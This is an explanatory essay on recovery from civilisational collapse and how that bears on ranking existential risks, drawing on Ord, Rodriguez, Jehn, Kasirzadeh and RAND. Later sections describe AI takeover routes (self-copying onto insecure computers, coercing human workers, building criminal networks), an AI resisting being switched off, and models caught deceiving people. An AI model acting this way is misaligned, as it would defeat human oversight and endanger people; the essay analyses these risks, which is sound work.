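In her second study, a draft from 2019–20, Rodriguez asks whether survivors would ever regain modern technology. She pessimistically assumes they have lost both industry and farming. She expects farming to return quickly, because it arose independently in several places once the climate settled after the last ice age.

Industrialization is harder to judge because it began independently only once, in Britain. Some historians think Rome or Song China came close. Song workshops had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, but growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Other historians think Britain's combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention was rare. The lack of a second independent industrial revolution doesn't prove that one was unlikely, because Britain's methods spread before anyone else had time to start one.

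Rodriguez assumes that industry would take 10,000 years on average to follow farming, or 90,000 on a pessimistic view. She then estimates how much faster or slower things would go the second time:

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Ruins and remaining natural resources | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 times |
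| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9–1 times |
| All multiplied together | About 3–90 times |

Dividing the two averages by these speeds gives 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic view. Most of the acceleration comes from institutions and values, an estimate that Rodriguez calls "very speculative". Without that factor, recovery would proceed at about 0.5 to 9 times the original speed, so it might take longer than industrialisation did originally. The multipliers are also less plausible over long timescales, because books that last for centuries cannot speed up a recovery that takes 33,000 years unless people keep copying them.

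The last step is to ask whether natural disasters would kill everyone first. From how long the genus *Homo* has survived, Rodriguez takes an annual extinction risk of one in 870,000. The chance of lasting *t* years is then

exp(−*t*/870,000)

This gives 99.99% for 100 years and 96.3% for 33,000 years. Rodriguez's published range is 97–99.99%. Her figures fit a slightly different formula, 1/(1 + *t*/870,000), where *t* is the average length of an uncertain wait and the longest average is about 30,000 years.

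The choice of extinction rate matters more than the choice of formula. Ord's limit of one in 2,000 per century, or one in 200,000 per year, would reduce the chance of lasting 33,000 years to 85%. Rodriguez also tries a much higher limit of one in 14,000 per year, based on *Homo sapiens* alone, which gives a 32–93% chance of recovery in her pessimistic case.

Both calculations assume that humanity will recover if it lasts long enough, so scarce coal can slow recovery in this model but never prevent it. Allowing for a 20% chance that industry could not restart at all would multiply the result by 0.8, lowering it from 97–99.99% to about 78–80%. The original estimate can't be used to answer Hoyle because he rejected the assumption behind it.

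When Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably "substantially wrong" and said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. This would undermine her expectation that farming would return quickly, and burning the remaining coal to rebuild industry would add to the warming.

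Jehn uses a different method and reaches a similar timescale. He estimates that getting from hunting and gathering to a modern economy would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years for farming to become established, based on archaeology in the Near East and population downturns like those Riris and colleagues found. He allows another 2,500 years for early farmers to develop a complex pre-industrial society, a figure he takes from Wand and Hoyer (2024). By Jehn's account, they examined 23 regional histories in Seshat, a large historical database, and found that social complexity tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then level off.

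Industrialisation has taken about 500 years, judging by how the share of people working in agriculture has fallen since about 1500. China cut its share from about 80% to 25% in just 50 years, but it could borrow from countries that had already industrialised.

These times come only from transitions that succeeded, so they provide little evidence of how often such transitions fail. Jehn is fairly confident only about the middle step, which several regions completed independently. He doubts that farming would reappear as readily as Rodriguez expects, since humans lived without it for most of their history. Surviving crops and livestock would, however, give people a head start. He is also unsure about industry, because it arose only once and has since used up much of the accessible coal and metal.

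### Collapsing more than once

Rodriguez thinks the world probably has enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure that it has enough to rebuild many times. Each civilisation takes the easiest deposits first and leaves poorer ones behind. Scrap makes up for only part of this. If each round of recycling loses 5% of the metal, about half is gone after 13 rounds.

Rebuilding would also bring back nuclear weapons and other technologies that could cause another collapse. A simple model discussed among effective altruists combines this risk with the difficulty of rebuilding. It defines "recovery" as regaining the technology to destroy civilisation, roughly the level of 1945, and "success" as then settling other star systems without another collapse.

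Suppose the risk of collapse is *r* per year and a first civilisation needs *N* years to get through the dangerous period. Each collapse then multiplies that time by *f*, because resources are scarcer. Once the *k*th civilisation has recovered, its chance of success is

(1 − *r*)^(*N* × *f*^(*k* − 1))

Suppose the yearly risk is 0.3% and the dangerous period lasts 120 years. About 80 of those years have passed since 1945, so today's civilisation has 40 left and an 89% chance of getting through them. After a collapse, the next civilisation would have to start the 120 years again and would have a 70% chance, even with no loss of resources. If scarcity made its progress four times slower, it would face 480 years of danger and have a 24% chance. If progress then slowed fourfold again, a third civilisation would face 1,920 years and have a chance of about 0.3%.

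In this model, humanity always keeps some chance of success, so no single collapse is final. But Ord counts a collapse as unrecoverable even if a slight chance of recovery remains. By similar reasoning, repeated collapses could together amount to an existential catastrophe.

The numbers are mostly guesswork. The 40 remaining years come from doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long it will take to build a Mars colony. The model also keeps the yearly risk constant, although a society too poor to advance quickly might build fewer weapons. The slowdown from scarce resources, *f*, is the hardest number to estimate, and it makes a large difference. If *f* were 1.4 instead of 4, the second civilisation's chance would be 60% instead of 24%.

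## Does the recovery argument put AI at the top of the list?

On Ord's figures, AI ranks above nuclear war even if humanity could never recover from a nuclear war. His optimism about recovery widens the gap from 2:1 to 100:1. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is far lower than Ord does could still rank nuclear war first. The order also depends on whether risks should be ranked by permanent losses.

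### Ord's estimates

*The Precipice* gives these chances of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, including dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
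| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

These are personal judgements, and Ord warns in the book that each could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size could make the risk from engineered pandemics equal to the risk from AI, but the risks from nuclear war and climate change would still be far lower. The total also assumes that people will respond to the dangers. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate would be about one in three if people continued to mostly ignore them.

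He reaches the AI figure in two steps. He gives a 50% chance that somebody creates AI more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 50% matches what surveys of AI experts and of the public found at the time. For the 20%, Ord points out that the researchers trying to align AI with human values find the task extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. Koehler replied that this is a strong claim about a disaster that nobody wants and that people would cause themselves. Ord answered that obvious danger did not stop countries from building nuclear weapons. He also expects developers to disagree about the risk from AI, and those who think it is small to go ahead. But he is not firmly committed to the figure, and says it would take little evidence to move someone from 10% to 2%.

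### What Ord has changed since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said which way the four main risks had moved but gave no new numbers, because he thought none had moved far enough to justify them.

Climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for a path between the two lowest of the four standard scenarios, and climate scientists had narrowed their range for the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Most of the existential risk came from the extreme cases, which now looked less likely.

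Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had stopped funding it. Ord had rated the risk from nuclear war low partly because nobody had a solid account of how existing arsenals could permanently end civilisation. He now expected those arsenals to grow, "perhaps a long way", so that reason may stop applying.

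Ord saw no clear rise or fall in the risk from pandemics or AI. Covid vaccines arrived within a year, compared with a previous record of ten, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models had learned a great deal about human values from human writing and did not inherently pursue goals, which made them less like the AI he had feared in 2020. But the largest technology companies had started racing each other.

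In the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that newer training methods had made language models behave more like goal-seeking agents again, and that researchers had caught some of them deliberately deceiving people. He thought AI was the greatest risk, at least this decade.

In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He means AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the speed of scientific progress. Someone who gives even odds by 2038 should give much better than even odds by 2120, so the 50% in his original calculation now looks too low. If it rose to 90% and the 20% stayed the same, the risk would be 18%. This is only an illustration, since Ord may also have changed his mind about the 20%.

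### How recovery enters the ranking

For any disaster that humanity might recover from, the existential risk is

chance of the disaster × chance of no recovery if it happens

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. The 2% is low mainly because some places would probably escape the worst. New Zealand and south-eastern Australia are unlikely to be major targets, and their coasts would moderate the cold and supply fish. Ord sees no clear reason why industrial society would collapse there, even if it could no longer import microprocessors. He also notes that scientists now working on nuclear winter do not suggest it would cause extinction. Most of his remaining worry concerns effects that nobody has thought of, because nuclear weapons existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter.

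In the table below, only the first row uses Ord's own figures. The other rows are illustrative.

| Chance of war | Chance of no recovery | Existential risk | Ord's AI risk compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 100 times as large |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 10 times as large |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | Twice as large |

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of not recovering from a collapse at 0.1%, and others at 90%. If every full-scale war caused a collapse, the risk from nuclear war would be 0.005% on the first estimate and 4.5% on the second. Even the higher figure is less than half of Ord's 10% for AI, although it would move nuclear war above engineered pandemics.

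The 5% for nuclear war includes wars that humanity recovers from, whereas Ord's 10% for AI counts only cases where humanity permanently loses its potential. He has already allowed for recovery in the 20%, but he doesn't say how much.

A much lower estimate of AI risk can reverse the order. Suppose someone accepts Ord's 50% chance of AI that surpasses humanity but thinks the chance of then losing control is only 1%. The AI risk is then 0.5%, and nuclear war is the larger risk if the chance of no recovery exceeds 10%. With an AI risk of 2%, the chance of no recovery would have to exceed 40%. The debate about coal and lost skills therefore matters most to people who doubt that AI is very dangerous, since under Ord's own AI estimate the order stays the same even if recovery is impossible.

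The recovery argument similarly lowers the existential risk from climate change. Ord looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and still found substantial areas where people could live. Wiblin suggested that if the world could feed only a billion people, it might have too few specialists to keep advancing. Ord replied that the world kept developing when it last had a billion people, and that survivors would also know much of what people know now. He accepted that Wiblin's argument must hold at some population size, since ten people could not build a modern economy.

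### How large is the AI risk now?

Some recent estimates are well above Ord's. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median chance of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. That question was not limited to AI, so the closest comparison is Ord's one in six for all risks. The respondents are also likely to be more worried than most people.

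AI researchers in general are more divided. In a survey of 2,778 of them published in 2024, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The rest put the risk below Ord's figure.

All these figures are judgements, and nobody can check them against a record of past takeovers. Timothy Gowers, a prominent mathematician, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that until recently he worried more about climate change than about AI. He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. His uncertainty is reasonable given how much the experts disagree, but it leaves the top of the ranking less settled than Ord's table suggests.

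### Why a takeover differs from a plague

After the Black Death passed, the survivors could farm the empty land and move to the empty towns. An AI takeover would leave an AI in control that could prevent people from rebuilding, or at least from regaining power. If it did, recovery would depend much less on how many people survived and what books they had.

Wiblin argued that to end humanity's control of its future, a threat has to arise, spread across the world and then overcome the people who remain. The last step is hard for a disease because some people live in very remote places or happen to be aboard submarines, but a hostile AI could go looking for them. Ord agreed that intent makes the later steps easier to imagine, at least in outline.

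Ord doesn't think such an AI would need robots. Hitler and Stalin each started as one person and gained control of a large share of the world's military power by getting other people to act for them. An AI could copy itself onto millions of poorly protected computers, then pay, threaten or persuade people to do physical work. Ord imagines it building up a criminal network until it had the power of a state. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he adds that an AI would not need to hate people or crave power. Money and influence help with almost any goal, and a system can't achieve its goal if people switch it off.

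The nearest historical parallel to an AI takeover is the conquest of the Americas, where the newcomers stayed and the Inca state never returned. But human conquerors die, quarrel and lose wars of independence, so some conquered peoples eventually regain control. An AI could make copies of itself that do not age, which might remove one of the usual ways of regaining control.

That still doesn't establish that a takeover would last. An AI would depend on power stations, chip factories and mines, and would have to keep them running after defeating the people who used to operate them. If it failed, its control might end and survivors could start to rebuild. Rival AI systems might also fight each other. "AI takeover" usually means a lasting loss of control, which makes it unrecoverable by definition, but it is unclear how many attempts to seize power would succeed for long enough to count as takeovers.

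### AI disasters that humanity could recover from

In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord discusses several dangers besides an AI takeover. A terrorist could use AI advice to make a pathogen. Survivors would then face a disease rather than an opponent, so the evidence from past plagues would apply, but only up to the death rates that societies have survived before. If an AI-run cyberattack or a faulty system shut down electricity and water across a continent, engineers elsewhere could help with repairs. A longer, worldwide failure would be closer to the ruin of Egypt's canals after the Black Death.

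It is harder to say whether people could recover from a dictatorship that used AI to seize power. Past dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who could desert them. An army of drones that obeyed the ruler personally would not desert, so the regime might survive much longer. Ord also worries that AI systems could earn their own income and outcompete people for work. People might grow richer for a while as a rising share of the world's money and power went to the machines. He does not know which of these dangers is greatest, and warns that some ways of reducing one would make another worse.

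In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and overwhelming, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, economic disruption and loss of trust. Society might recover from any one of these harms, but together they weaken it until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

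Kasirzadeh's distinction makes it harder to classify each AI disaster separately as recoverable or unrecoverable. Accumulative harm gives people time to notice and respond, although they may not agree that anything is wrong. And if the final collapse also shut down the data centres, AI could no longer prevent a recovery, and survivors would face the same problems of fuel, farming and lost skills as after a nuclear war.

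In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND asked whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They could not describe a case in which AI would definitely cause extinction, but they could not rule it out. Humans are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, so killing them all would be immensely difficult. An AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and keep operating without them.

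This is good evidence against assuming that any powerful, hostile AI would easily exterminate humanity. It is weaker evidence against Ord's 10% estimate, because an AI that kept people alive but permanently powerless would also cause an existential catastrophe. Such an AI could use human workers to avoid having to operate without human help, unless people refused to cooperate.

### Is permanence the right thing to rank?

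In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the usual definitions of existential risk depend on contested values. They say the field's founding approach, in which they include *The Precipice*, combines the hope that humans will develop into something better, the aim of maximising total wellbeing, and the view that the far future matters more than the present. They point out that, on Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would, and they doubt that most people would agree.

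This objection directly affects the recovery term. If survivors rebuilt peaceful farming societies but never regained industry, Ord would count that as an unrecoverable collapse. Someone who cares mainly about whether people live good lives might call it a recovery.

It also affects how far to discount disasters that humanity does recover from. Suppose a full-scale nuclear war would kill five billion people and an AI takeover would kill all eight billion. With a 5% chance of war and a 10% chance of takeover, the expected deaths are 250 million and 800 million. AI still comes first, but by about three to one rather than a hundred to one. If the chance of takeover were 2%, the expected deaths from it would fall to 160 million and nuclear war would come first. Cremer and Kemp would rather study extinction and catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are valuable, and give the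 public more say over that question.

Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophic risks, raises a different problem in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to be unrecoverable or to end in extinction, though he rules out neither. He thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world. Survivors might regain today's technology but live under much worse governments, and a formula that treats recovery as all or nothing would leave out that loss.

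Ord accepted a similar point when Koehler asked about a disaster that only reduced humanity's potential. He said that losing half of that potential would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe. Small losses could therefore matter a great deal. If a world that recovered from nuclear war were on average 10% worse over the long run, a 5% chance of war with a 98% chance of recovery would add the equivalent of 0.49% existential risk, nearly five times Ord's original 0.1%. But nobody knows how large this effect is, or even whether it is harmful, since survivors might build better institutions than the ones they lost.

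Recoverable disasters can also make other disasters more likely. Ord accounts for this with what he calls risk factors, which raise the total existential risk whether or not they could destroy humanity's potential themselves. He measures a risk factor by how much the total would fall without it. He thinks removing the threat of war between great powers would cut the total by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total at one in six, so a tenth of it is one in 60, about 17 times his direct estimate for nuclear war.

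For climate change, he guesses that the effect is between 0.1% and 1%, partly because strained governments would be less able to deal with AI and engineered diseases. He gives less weight to scenarios in which two rare disasters strike together. If each has a one in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. The combination would matter much only if the disasters were strongly linked, and Ord notes that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk take such links more seriously than he does.

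Risk factors can overlap, so their effects do not have to add up to the total existential risk. They can still change what people should work on. Someone trying to reduce tension between the United States and China may do more to reduce existential risk than someone tracking asteroids, even though humanity would probably recover from most wars between the two countries.
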